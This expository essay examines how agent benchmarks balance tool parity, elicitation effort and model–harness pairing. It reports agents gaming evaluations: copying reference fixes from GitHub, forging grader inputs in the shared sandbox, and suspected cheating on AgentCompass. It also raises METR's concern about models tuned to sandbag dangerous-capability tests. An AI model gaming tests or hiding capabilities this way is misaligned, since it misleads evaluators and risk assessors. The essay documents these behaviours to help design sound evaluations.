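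A uniform limit can affect some models more than others. Early trials showed that the planned cap on output was cutting off successful work by models that reason at length, so the researchers raised it before the freeze. They kept another rule, which ends an attempt without a reminder if the model replies with text and no tool call. This rule applies to every model, but it disadvantages those that tend to announce what they are about to do.

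Benchmarks also define equal settings differently. Claw-Eval sets every model's temperature to zero and its reasoning to the highest level available. AGIBenchmark leaves both at the developer's defaults, with temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. Neither policy is clearly neutral, and the choice can change scores substantially. When Ye and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from low to high, the share of workflow tasks it passed in all three attempts rose by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's share never moved by more than 3.7 points.

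### Why a list of permitted tools is not enough

A contract like AGIBenchmark's works because its agents have no shell and no network. Most coding benchmarks need a shell, which gives the agent access to every program on the computer, so an official command set with one entry may in practice include thousands of commands. If the computer is on the internet, the agent can also use search engines, package libraries and code-sharing websites.

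This matters a great deal for benchmarks like SWE-bench Pro, because the real fixes for their tasks are usually public. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The other 114 tasks are almost 16% of the 731 in the benchmark at that stage. The model may have failed some of them the second time by bad luck, since agents don't solve the same tasks on every attempt. Still, a gap of that size could easily decide a ranking. The 237 suggest that the model often copied an answer it could have worked out for itself, so the number of copied solutions is a poor guide to how far copying raised the score.

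Looking up the answer doesn't technically violate tooling parity, because every model with the same shell and the same open network has the same opportunity to do it. But the benchmark then rewards models for doing so, and a model that works out the answer itself may score lower than one that looks it up.

Dan and colleagues responded with what they call a locked protocol. It has four main parts:

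- While the agent works, its sandbox can connect only to the model endpoint, the address at which the harness reaches the model.
- Web tools that run outside the sandbox are off. Some harnesses carry out searches elsewhere, so cutting the sandbox's own connection would leave those searches working.
- The project's git history, the record of its past versions, no longer contains the fix. In the original benchmark, an agent could find later changes to the code without going online at all.
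- The grader takes the agent's changes to the code, applies them to a fresh copy of the container (the sealed environment that holds the task) and runs the tests there.

The last measure, grading in a clean container, addresses a different kind of cheating. The original benchmark graded the work in the same sandbox the agent had used. It restored the test files first, but agents could still alter other things the grader relied on. Dan and colleagues found that some agents did this when they couldn't download a fix. These changes aren't part of the agent's code, so they don't carry over to a clean container. The researchers also audit records of the agents' actions, because a clean container can't expose every forgery.

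With the network open, 32 of 642 attempts by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites, and 25 (about 4% of all attempts) downloaded the project that the task came from. This is far below the rate of copying in the earlier case. Models with the same access can evidently use it very differently, so controlling network access is particularly important in a comparison.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, is less strict. It blocks known code-sharing sites and leaves the rest of the internet open. Dan and colleagues cite its finding that, with leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Blocking a list of sites removes a lot of copying but misses any site not on the list, a problem that allowing only a single address avoids.

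The stricter rule has drawbacks. An agent can no longer download a missing package, so the designers have to put everything it needs into the container beforehand. Dan and colleagues also had to add facts to a few task descriptions, such as that there was no network. Programmers often look things up, and a test without network access measures how well an agent works without that help, which may differ from how well it works in an office.

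The locked protocol also does not give every model the same tools. On the new version's results page, Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in Claude Code, Kimi K3 solves 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9% in Codex. The agents worked under the same restrictions but in different harnesses, although Dan and colleagues found in their own harness study that, for open-weight models, the choice of harness affected cost more than accuracy. To give every model the same commands, an evaluator needs a shared harness as well as the locked protocol.

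### A checklist for designers

Before the first scored run, a designer should freeze the following items and prepare to publish them with the results:

- The exact text of every tool schema and error message, with a list of the tools available on each task if they vary.
- The container, including its installed programs and any documentation inside it, and the rule for what it can reach on the network. Tools that run on somebody else's servers belong here too.
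- The system prompt, the parser and the code of the loop, with a version number. If the code treats any model differently, the designer should point to the place.
- The rules for shortening long outputs and for summarising or dropping old parts of the conversation.
- Every limit, what counts towards it, and what happens when an agent reaches it or replies without calling a tool. Machine resources and time limits need the same treatment.
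- Each model's exact version, temperature and reasoning level, and the policy behind those settings.
- The version of the task set, the grading code, and the place where grading happens.

After the runs, the designer should report the share of rejected calls for every model, including those with the highest rejection rates, and the number of attempts that ended for each reason. The designer should also publish the full logs, where privacy and test security allow, so that outsiders can check whether the agents used only the permitted commands.

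## The case for testing each model with the tools it was built for

Developers train their models on different tools, so a shared harness may be familiar to one model and strange to another. Similarly, a typist who learned on another layout will do badly in a typing test on a standard keyboard for reasons that have little to do with skill. Some people therefore argue that identical commands can give models unequal opportunities. They think a fair evaluator should put equal effort into elicitation, which means bringing out each model's best performance.

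With a shared harness H, an evaluator compares B(M2,H) with B(M1,H). The elicitation view replaces this with

B(M2, h(M2,E)) − B(M1, h(M1,E))

where h(M,E) is the best harness an evaluator can find for model M with effort E. Instead of trying to keep the interaction between model and harness small, people who favour elicitation want each model to have a harness that suits it, because they count skill with familiar tools as part of what the model can do. A cheap way to approximate h(M,E) is to use the tools the developer recommends, since the developer has already done much of the searching.

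### How the native tools differ

Anthropic and OpenAI both document the editing tools they train their models on, and the two designs have little in common. In the example in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a Python file, primes.py, is missing a colon at the end of one line. Claude reads the file with the "view" command. It then calls "str_replace" with the path, the old text, `for num in range(2, limit + 1)`, and the new text, which is the same line with a colon. The old text has to match the file exactly, including the spaces. If it matches in more than one place, the harness should return an error message with a request for more context. The other two commands create a file and insert text after a given line.

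OpenAI's models write a patch, which is a line-by-line description of a change. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, each call creates, updates or deletes one file, and the change itself is in a format called V4A. To fix the missing colon, the model would update primes.py with something like this:

```
@@
     primes = []
-    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
+    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
```

The minus sign marks a line to remove and the plus sign a line to add. The unmarked line stays unchanged and helps the harness find where to make the edit. The patch tool can't read files, so the model needs a shell or another tool for that. Claude's editor can read files but has no command for deleting them.

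Neither company asks programmers to supply a schema for its tool. OpenAI says its model can already write the operations, and Anthropic says the schema is built into the model and can't be changed. Giving every model the same tool descriptions is therefore awkward. An evaluator could write an imitation of Claude's editor for GPT models, but those models wouldn't have been trained to use it.

Both companies claim that the training helps. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents and recovers from errors more gracefully with them. In *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI strongly recommends its exact patch tool because it trained the model "to excel at this diff format". It also describes updating the tools as a major way to improve performance, and says that custom tools can work but need more tuning.

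Prompts can matter in the same way. OpenAI advises programmers to delete any instruction to announce a plan or give status updates, because these instructions can make GPT-5.3-Codex stop before the work is done. Suppose an evaluator gives every model the same prompt, which asks for a plan first, and ends an attempt whenever a reply contains no tool call, as AGIBenchmark does. GPT-5.3-Codex may then fail tasks for a reason its developer has documented, even though every model was treated identically.

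These recommendations come from companies that sell the models, so they're weaker evidence than an experiment would be. OpenAI also states that GPT-5.3-Codex can reliably read files with ordinary functions instead of shell commands, so training on one set of tools hasn't prevented the model from using others. The documentation makes it plausible that a shared set of tools puts some models at a disadvantage, but experiments are needed to measure how much it lowers their scores.

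### Native tools in one harness

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 coding tasks that engineers wrote for projects they knew well. It used one platform's harness, which calls the models directly rather than through a product such as Claude Code. Every model got the same tasks, prompts, containers, step limit and grading, but the tools and the details of the agent loop depended on the provider. The scores below are averages that include partial credit.

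| Model | Tools | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Shell, Anthropic's text editor | 67.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Shell, with edits as patches | 63.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shell, Anthropic's text editor | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shell, and six tools for reading, replacing, writing, searching, finding and listing | 40.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Shell, and five generic tools for reading, editing, writing, searching and finding | 33.5 |
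| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The same generic list as Qwen | 32.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | The same generic list as Qwen | 32.2 |

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose this setup because it is closer than a single shell tool to how companies train and deploy their models. They concede that part of a gap between two models could therefore come from how their tools are designed, and they plan to rerun every model in a shared harness with one tool.

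The concession matters more for some gaps than for others. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 had the same tools, so tools can't explain the 20.8-point gap between them. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had different tools, but the 3.6-point gap between them isn't statistically significant. The gaps between the leaders and the bottom three do deserve suspicion. Vrdoljak and colleagues say their harness offers the schemas that each provider trains its models on, yet Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok come from three different companies and got one generic list. It's unlikely that all three companies trained their models on exactly those tools.

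DeepSeek's result is especially hard to interpret. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is within a point of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, where every model gets only a shell, but 34.8 points behind on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Perhaps the shell suits DeepSeek better than the generic list does. But ExpertCrowd-SWE also has different grading and different tasks, which its designers selected for difficulty. Vrdoljak and colleagues think these differences probably explain the wider spread. The shared-harness rerun should help distinguish between these explanations.

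### A mixture of products

Other evaluators go further and run models in complete commercial products. The Terminal-Bench team, which once built a neutral harness for its own tasks, reports results for version 3.0 in three products. GPT-5.6 Sol solves 34.4% of the tasks in Codex, Fable 5 solves 33.8% in Claude Code, and Grok 4.5 solves 17.8% in Cursor CLI. The team argues for allowing internet access because agents show their capabilities best with their full set of tools, which is an equally good reason to use native harnesses.

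The chart has an odd entry at the bottom. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, scores 5.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

This happens on a larger scale in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026). Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as upgrading an interpreter from one version of a programming language to the next, and the agent builds on its own earlier code. An attempt counts as solved only if every step gets full credit. Nine models made four attempts at each task, with no custom tools or prompts added to the harnesses.

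| Model | Harness | Developer's own harness? | Attempts solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | Yes | 18.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | Yes | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | mini-SWE-agent | No | 10.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex CLI | Yes | 10.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | Yes | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Code | No | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Claude Code | No | 4.0 |
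| MiMo 2.6 Pro | Claude Code | No | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | Yes | 1.4 |

Only five of the nine models ran in their developers' own harnesses. Gemini ran in a harness with a single shell tool, although Google has its own command-line agent, Gemini CLI. The choice of harness also affected reasoning effort, because each model ran at the highest level its harness supported.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect each model in combination with its harness, but they didn't pair models with harnesses by a single rule. Five models ran in Claude Code, where Opus 5.5 beats DeepSeek by 12 points with the same tools. Advocates of elicitation would object that Claude has an advantage in a harness built for it. Opus 5.5 also beats Gemini by 8.4 points, but the two ran in different harnesses, so advocates of parity would object. A ranking of all nine models is open to both objections.

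It isn't clear what Zeng and colleagues should have done instead. Some developers have no well-known harness of their own, and programmers do use Claude Code with other companies' models. But the rule "test each model with its native tools" only covers models that have native tools. For the rest, evaluators have to decide how much effort to put into finding a good harness.

### Why risk assessors want a high estimate

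People who test whether models are dangerous have a separate argument for elicitation. They mostly want to know what a skilled user could get a model to do, so a weak harness is a problem for them even if every model has the same one.

The reason is simple. Whatever harness H an evaluator picks,

B(M,H) ≤ the highest B(M,H′) over all harnesses H′ that somebody might use.

A score from one harness is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do (leaving aside chance and broken tests). This matters if, for example, a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If its model solves 42% in a plain shared harness but would solve 55% in a better one, a company that uses the plain harness will conclude that it can release the model without the safeguards. A harness that takes 13 points off every model's score doesn't change their ranking,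 but it makes every model look safer than it is.

METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, bases its guidelines on this reasoning. The guidelines say evaluators should use the best harness and tools available, choosing the highest-performing version if there are several. METR gives three reasons. A thief or an employee might modify the model to improve it. Users of a popular model will try many different approaches. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping the dangerous ability, which is harder to hide if the evaluator actively tries to bring it out.

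The UK's AI Security Institute takes much the same position. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes avoiding underestimates of risky capabilities as a key priority. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, refers to numerous cases in which people drew out a model's hidden capabilities, sometimes long after its release.

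A fair comparison requires equal effort on every model, but a safety assessment requires enough effort on each one. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power, so how much is enough depends on which actors the evaluator is worried about. If one model seems close to a dangerous threshold, a risk assessor should work harder on it than on the others, even though this would make a ranking of the models unfair.

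### Which failures to fix

METR's guidelines also explain how to elicit a model without going on forever. The evaluator practises on one set of tasks, the dev set, and then scores the model on another, the test set. What to do about a failure depends on its cause:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. An agent might hand in an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. The evaluator should repair these wherever they occur, even on the test set.
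- Real failures have no obvious fix. If a model reasons badly about a tricky technical concept, the evaluator should try to improve its performance on the dev set but let any remaining failures on the test set stand.
- Tradeoffs are failures with a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for instance, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can repair these on the test set too, or work on them only beforehand.

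The evaluator can stop working on the dev set after dealing with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important ones if new types keep appearing.

This procedure conflicts with the rules of benchmarks like Claw-Eval. METR lists the failure to follow simple formatting among the spurious failures, so an evaluator who sees a model put dates in the wrong format should fix the problem. Claw-Eval bans per-model code, so the same mistake counts as a failure. Both policies are sensible. An agent that can plan a cyberattack but gets the dates wrong is still dangerous, since an attacker can correct them in a minute. An office worker choosing a model might reasonably prefer one that gets the dates right without help.

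METR itself called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

If native harnesses bring out much more of a model's ability, METR's measurements should be too low, because most of them use two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe uses several helpers before each action. One gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online discussion of METR's methods, includes the remark that the "general consensus" favours Codex for GPT models.

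One of METR's tests of this, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), compares Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It compares their time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR randomly resampled the results many times to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, although the GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, METR's own harness.

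This was a fairly demanding test of the native harnesses. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct, so METR compared each product with the harness that seemed to suit its model better. The products also ran without a user, although people mostly use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when nobody was there to reply. In the products' favour, METR looked for tasks on which they did much worse than its own harnesses and rescored runs that had failed for technical reasons, such as a stray space in a correct answer.

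METR also considered whether the products needed a larger token budget. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens in both harnesses, and its Claude Code results had not clearly levelled off by then. With 32 million tokens, the preliminary estimate barely changed. The choice of model is a limitation that is harder to dismiss, because METR ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI tuned for that kind of work. METR considers it plausible that the tuned model is much better at using Codex, though it doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

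This is good evidence that native harnesses don't always give a large boost. But it covers only two models, and a time horizon is an imprecise measure, so a modest advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. In CAIS's runs on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 gained 4 points in Codex, which suggests that the effect may vary with the model and the tasks.

METR doesn't insist on its own harnesses. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it now uses a small dev set to choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and others for each new model. It then runs the chosen agent six times on every task in a larger test set.

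### What counts as equal effort

Evaluators have no agreed unit for elicitation effort. They could count engineers' hours, money, trial runs or the number of harnesses tried, and two models treated equally by one measure could be treated unequally by another. Even an hour of the same engineer's time doesn't help every model equally because, as AISI admits, current elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model to the next.

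Native harnesses make it harder to compare the effort spent on each model, because most of that effort happened earlier, inside the companies. OpenAI tuned the prompt it recommends for GPT-5.3-Codex against its own internal tests, and a GPT model run in Codex benefits from that work. DeepSeek run in an unmodified Claude Code benefits from work that Anthropic did for Claude. Even if the evaluator spent ten minutes on each, the two models haven't received equal effort in any useful sense.

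One remedy is to fix a tuning budget in advance, so that every model gets the same candidate harnesses, dev tasks, number of trial runs and engineer hours. Models may not benefit equally, but outsiders can check whether the evaluator kept to the budget. METR's limit of five types of failure is a looser version, since fixing five failures may take an afternoon for one model and a month for another. A tuning budget also gives models without a native harness a fair chance of getting a suitable one.

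Developers usually know more than outside evaluators about how to get the best from their own models. Without OpenAI's warning about plans, an outsider might take weeks to discover the problem, or never discover it. Evaluators rely on this knowledge, as METR did when it drew partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But developers also have an interest in the result. A company wants a high score when it advertises its model, and may prefer a low one when regulators ask whether the model is dangerous.

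### Choosing the best of several harnesses

There is also a statistical trap. Suppose a model would solve 50% of tasks in the long run in each of several harnesses, so that the choice of harness makes no difference at all. An evaluator tries k of them on 100 tasks and reports the highest score. If each attempt is an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of a score is

σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

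The expected highest score from k harnesses is about 50 + c × 5, where c is 0.56 for two harnesses and 1.03 for four. An evaluator who tries four harnesses will therefore report about 55% on average for a model whose true rate is 50%, while a model with the same true rate and only one harness will get about 50%. The inflation may be smaller in practice, because real harnesses differ and real tasks are less random than coin tosses, but it always favours the model with more tries.

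A separate test set solves this problem. If the evaluator picks the harness on the dev set and then runs only that harness on new tasks, the lucky dev scores don't count. The evaluator may still pick the wrong harness, especially if the dev set is small, but that mistake lowers the final score. Tuning can also overfit to the dev set, which is why METR treats a dev score far above the test score as a warning sign. Risk assessors want to avoid underestimates, but they can't learn what an attacker could do from a score that is high by luck.

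This approach works only if evaluators publish the configurations. The table of harnesses in *Multi-step SWE* shows that some of the nine scores share a harness, and the list of tools in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows which models got the generic set. METR also asks evaluators to explain every imperfect run on the test set and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. If that team raises DeepSeek's score by 15 points in an afternoon by swapping its editing tool, the original comparison understated what DeepSeek can do, however many hours the first team spent on it.

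## The case for scoring the model and harness as a pair

Advocates of equal tools and advocates of equal effort both want a score for the model alone. Other researchers argue that an agent benchmark can't provide one, because each score measures a model and a harness together, and that leaderboards should name both. For example, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares complete model–harness systems.

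Evaluators apply this view in two ways. Some rank complete systems without separating the model's contribution from the harness's. Others run each of several models in several harnesses and use the scores to estimate how much the models, the harnesses and the pairings each contribute.

### Ranking complete systems

Ranking systems is useful in practice because nobody uses an agent without a harness. A company that wants an agent has to choose a model and harness together, and it cares about that combination's success rate and price.

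Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, supports this kind of choice. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, gave nine models one attempt at every task in each of two harnesses. One was Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench project's terminal agent. The other was the developer's own agent for GPT, Claude and Gemini, and Claude Code for the remaining six models. These are the top nine of the 18 results:

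| Pair | Tasks solved (%) | Cost of the run ($) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.0 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 20.7 | 269 |
| GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 | 19.5 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Terminus 2 | 15.9 | 293 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 13.4 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 | 11.0 | 89 |
| GLM 5.2 in Terminus 2 | 9.8 | 52 |
| GLM 5.2 in Claude Code | 8.5 | 205 |
| Kimi K2.6 in Terminus 2 | 8.5 | 33 |

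A list of models alone would leave out some of what a buyer needs to know. GLM 5.2 costs four times as much in Claude Code as in Terminus 2 and solves one fewer task. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the extra cost to caching. When Claude Code reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, it rarely got the discount for input the provider had already processed.

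The scores also depend on how fast the provider's computers are. The designers set most time limits at 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's running time. *Harbor-Index*, Terminal-Bench's announcement of the benchmark, defends this by saying that real users want quick solutions. Open-weight models ran out of time on 31 to 46% of tasks, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The open-weight models took no more steps than the others, but each step took longer. A score for the pair therefore also reflects the service running the model, and a buyer who runs GLM 5.2 on faster machines might get a better score.

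The ranking is rough because it rests on 82 tasks with one attempt at each. GPT-5.5 solved seven more tasks in Codex than in Terminus 2. The announcement gives GPT-5.5 in Codex 25.6% instead of 28.0%, a difference of two tasks, and reports no statistically significant gap between the two harnesses for any model. There was a clear difference on tasks that require looking at an image. In 12 of the 13 cases where a model solved such a task in only one harness, it was the native one, because Terminus 2 can't show the model images. On other tasks the split was nearly even, at 37 to 39.

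The choice of tasks is also slightly unfair to Gemini. The designers kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed. Anthropic and OpenAI then entered the ranking with newer models, while Google's entry was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failures had helped select the tasks.

### Candidates and conditions

Zhu and colleagues offer a way to keep rankings of systems apart from rankings of models. They ask an evaluator to make two decisions before running anything. The candidate boundary determines what is competing, the model or the complete agent. Anything inside the boundary may differ between competitors. The condition policy determines what happens to everything outside it, which the evaluator can either hold fixed or vary on purpose, in ways announced beforehand. Two kinds of candidate and two policies make four classes of comparison:

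| Candidate | Conditions held fixed | Conditions varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which model does better in this harness? | How much does a model's score change across these harnesses? |
| The complete agent | Which agent does better under common rules? | How well does an agent cope with, say, a smaller budget or a changed web? |

How to classify an experiment depends on whether the candidate is the model or the complete agent. Suppose an evaluator rewrites the system prompt and reruns the benchmark. If the candidate is the model, this tests whether its score depends on the prompt. If the candidate is the complete agent, the prompt is part of it, so the evaluator has created a new candidate. A difference that is neither part of the candidate nor a planned variation confounds the comparison.

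Zhu and colleagues compare this to motor racing. Engineers can fairly test two engines on a bench under the same load. A Formula 1 race is also a fair test, but it tests the car, driver, tyres and strategy together, so a faster lap doesn't prove that the car has the better engine.

They therefore want separate rankings for models and agents, with robustness results reported in each. A merged list could put two models in the wrong order. On Harbor-Index, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scores 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2, but GPT-5.5 beats Opus by 3.6 points when both run in Terminus 2 and by 7.3 points when each runs in its developer's harness. A list that used the first pair of scores would correctly rank those two agents for someone choosing between them, but it would mislead someone comparing the models.

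New versions of a benchmark cause a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest running a few of the same candidates on the old and new versions. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the candidates stay in the same order, the maintainers can link the two rankings. Otherwise they should start a new ranking.

This framework clears up much of the confusion, but it doesn't specify which harness an evaluator should hold fixed. Zhu and colleagues say that the reference harness need not be neutral as long as the evaluator discloses it and limits the claim accordingly. To find out how far the result carries over to other harnesses, an evaluator has to test each of several models with each of several harnesses.

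### Splitting up the scores in a grid

The SWE-bench Verified experiment by Zhang and colleagues is such a grid. Its three harnesses range from the minimal H1, through H2, to H3, which has self-checking and recovery. Each score is the average of two runs on 100 tasks.

| Pass rates (%) | H1 | H2 | H3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
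| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Write each score, as before, as the sum of the overall average, a model effect a(M), a harness effect b(H) and an interaction c(M,H). The model effect is the model's average minus the overall average, which comes to +0.06 for GLM-5.1, +0.89 for GPT-5.4 and −0.94 for Kimi K2.6. The variance due to the model is the average of the squares:

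(0.06² + 0.89² + 0.94²) / 3 ≈ 0.56 squared points.

The harness effects are −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06, so the variance due to the harness is

(4.94² + 0.11² + 5.06²) / 3 ≈ 16.67 squared points.

The interaction is whatever remains. Without it, GLM-5.1 in H3 would score 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06 = 63.2%. It actually scores 65.5%, so this pair's interaction is about +2.3 points. The average of all nine squared interactions is 1.81, or 9% of the total variance of about 19. The harness accounts for 88% and the model for 3%.

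Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid differently. For each model they calculate the variance of its scores across the harnesses, HV(M). For each harness they calculate the variance across the models, MV(H). They then average each and divide:

average HV = (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) / 3 = 18.48
average MV = (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) / 3 = 2.37
18.48 / 2.37 = 7.80

Harness variance is therefore 7.8 times model variance by this measure. But both numbers include the interaction. When GLM-5.1 moves from one harness to another, its score changes because b(H) changes and also because c(M,H) changes. The same goes for changing the model in a fixed harness. *MedicalHarness* proves that for any complete grid

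average HV = harness variance + interaction variance
average MV = model variance + interaction variance

and here 16.67 + 1.81 = 18.48 and 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37. About three quarters of the "model variance" in the ratio is really interaction. If the interaction were left out of both terms, the ratio would be about 30.

A large interaction pushes the ratio towards 1. If the interaction variance in this grid were 100 and the other two variances stayed the same, the ratio would be 1.16. A reader might conclude that models and harnesses matter about equally, even though most of the variation would come from the pairing. It is better to report all three variances. Zhang and colleagues also use HV and MV for the harness and model effects alone in one formula, so anyone who reuses their method should check which definition a number uses.

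### How much the grid supports

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to defend what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They argue that for long tasks and models of comparable strength, the harness often causes at least as much variation in scores as the model. They conclude that comparing models on such tasks may be misleading unless evaluators disclose the harness.

Zhang and colleagues argue partly from theory. When a command fails, the harness controls what information about the failure the model receives and how soon. They infer that an agent's response to errors is a property of the harness and doesn't improve with a better model.

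That goes too far. A minimal harness like mini-SWE-agent passes the error message back to the model, which has to work out what to do about it. *MedicalHarness* also shows that the same support can matter to one model and not to another. It removed the planning tool and the displayed plan from a test harness. On browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its typical attempt became much shorter. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score didn't change.

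The grid is good evidence that these harnesses affect these models' scores. Every model scored higher in H2 than in H1, and higher still in H3, with total gains of 8.5 to 13 points. The evidence that the harness changes the models' ranking is weaker.

Zhang and colleagues compare three models across three harnesses. Each comparison takes two models and two harnesses and checks whether the models change places when the harness changes. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, the most possible. If two models change places at all, their order under one harness is the opposite of their order under the other two. This makes two reversals for that pair of models, and there are three pairs.

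But all six reversals, the maximum possible, would occur 47% of the time if the three models were equally good and chance alone decided their order in each harness. The pattern is also weaker in the separate runs than in the averages. The first run had only three reversals, because GLM-5.1 tied with Kimi K2.6 in H1 and GPT-5.4 tied with Kimi K2.6 in H2.

Those three are more convincing. They all involve GLM-5.1, which gained more from H3 than the other models did. In both runs it trailed GPT-5.4 by 2 or 3 points in H1 and H2, then led by 2 points in H3. It also trailed Kimi K2.6 by 2 or 3 points in H2 and led by 5 in H3.

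Two runs are too few to show how stable the results are, even on these tasks. No pair's total changed by more than one task between runs, which is surprisingly little. If just ten of the 100 tasks were toss-ups, the two totals would typically differ by about two tasks. Repeating the same tasks also doesn't show how the pairs would score on different ones. If two agents get different results on 20 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 4.5 points. Most gaps between models in the grid are smaller than that, while the average gain from H1 to H3 is 10 points.

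The design also favours a high ratio. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard (44.6, 45.3 and 45.4), but built the harnesses to differ, starting from one with no retries, summaries or self-checking. They acknowledge this and don't claim that 7.8 is universal. Using only H2 and H3 reduces the ratio to 3.3, while using only H1 and H3 raises it to 8.8.

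### The answer depends on the sample

The formula for HV(M) treats the harnesses as a sample from some population, but nobody has a list of that population or an agreed way to draw from it. An evaluator can increase the harness share by including a crude harness, or reduce it by testing three polished products that work similarly.

The choice of models matters just as much. Suppose the grid had an invented fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every harness. The average HV would barely change, from 18.5 to 18.0, but the average MV would rise from 2.4 to 76.8. The ratio of HV to MV would fall from 7.8 to 0.23, even though the original nine scores stayed the same.

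Real studies vary in the same way. The table includes ratios calculated with Zhang and colleagues' formula from the published scores of Harbor-Index and *AgentCompass* (2026), a software system for running agents on many benchmarks.

| Tasks | Models | Harnesses | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified | 3, nearly tied | 3, built to differ | 7.8 |
| *MedicalHarness*: searching long patient histories | 3 | 5 | 1.45 |
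| *MedicalHarness*: the same tasks | 5 | 5 | 0.64 |
| *MedicalHarness*: clinical calculations | 5 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Shi and colleagues: Harbor-Index | 9, from weak to strong | Terminus 2 and a native or commercial harness | 0.07 |
| *AgentCompass*: SWE-bench Pro | 7, from weak to strong | mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands | 0.04 |

The two *MedicalHarness* rows on patient histories differ only in the number of models, yet the ratio is above 1 in one row and below 1 in the other. In the *AgentCompass* results, GLM-5.2 leads in both harnesses, but an analysis of two coding benchmarks flagged 39% of its correct solutions for suspected cheating. Leaving GLM-5.2 out raises the ratio only to 0.07.

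Shi and colleagues reach a similar result on a much larger scale. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in Terminus 2 and in its developer's harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that estimated effects spanned 45 points across models and 9 across harnesses, and concluded that the model matters more. However, their models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a wide spread was almost guaranteed. Their statistical model also had no interaction term, so it could not estimate whether a harness helps some models more than others.

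None of these results refutes Zhang and colleagues, who limit their thesis to comparable frontier models. But "comparable" needs an independent definition. Otherwise a defender of the thesis could answer any study in which models matter more than harnesses by saying that the models weren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues admit that their definition is informal and relies on leaderboard scores, which themselves depend on harnesses.

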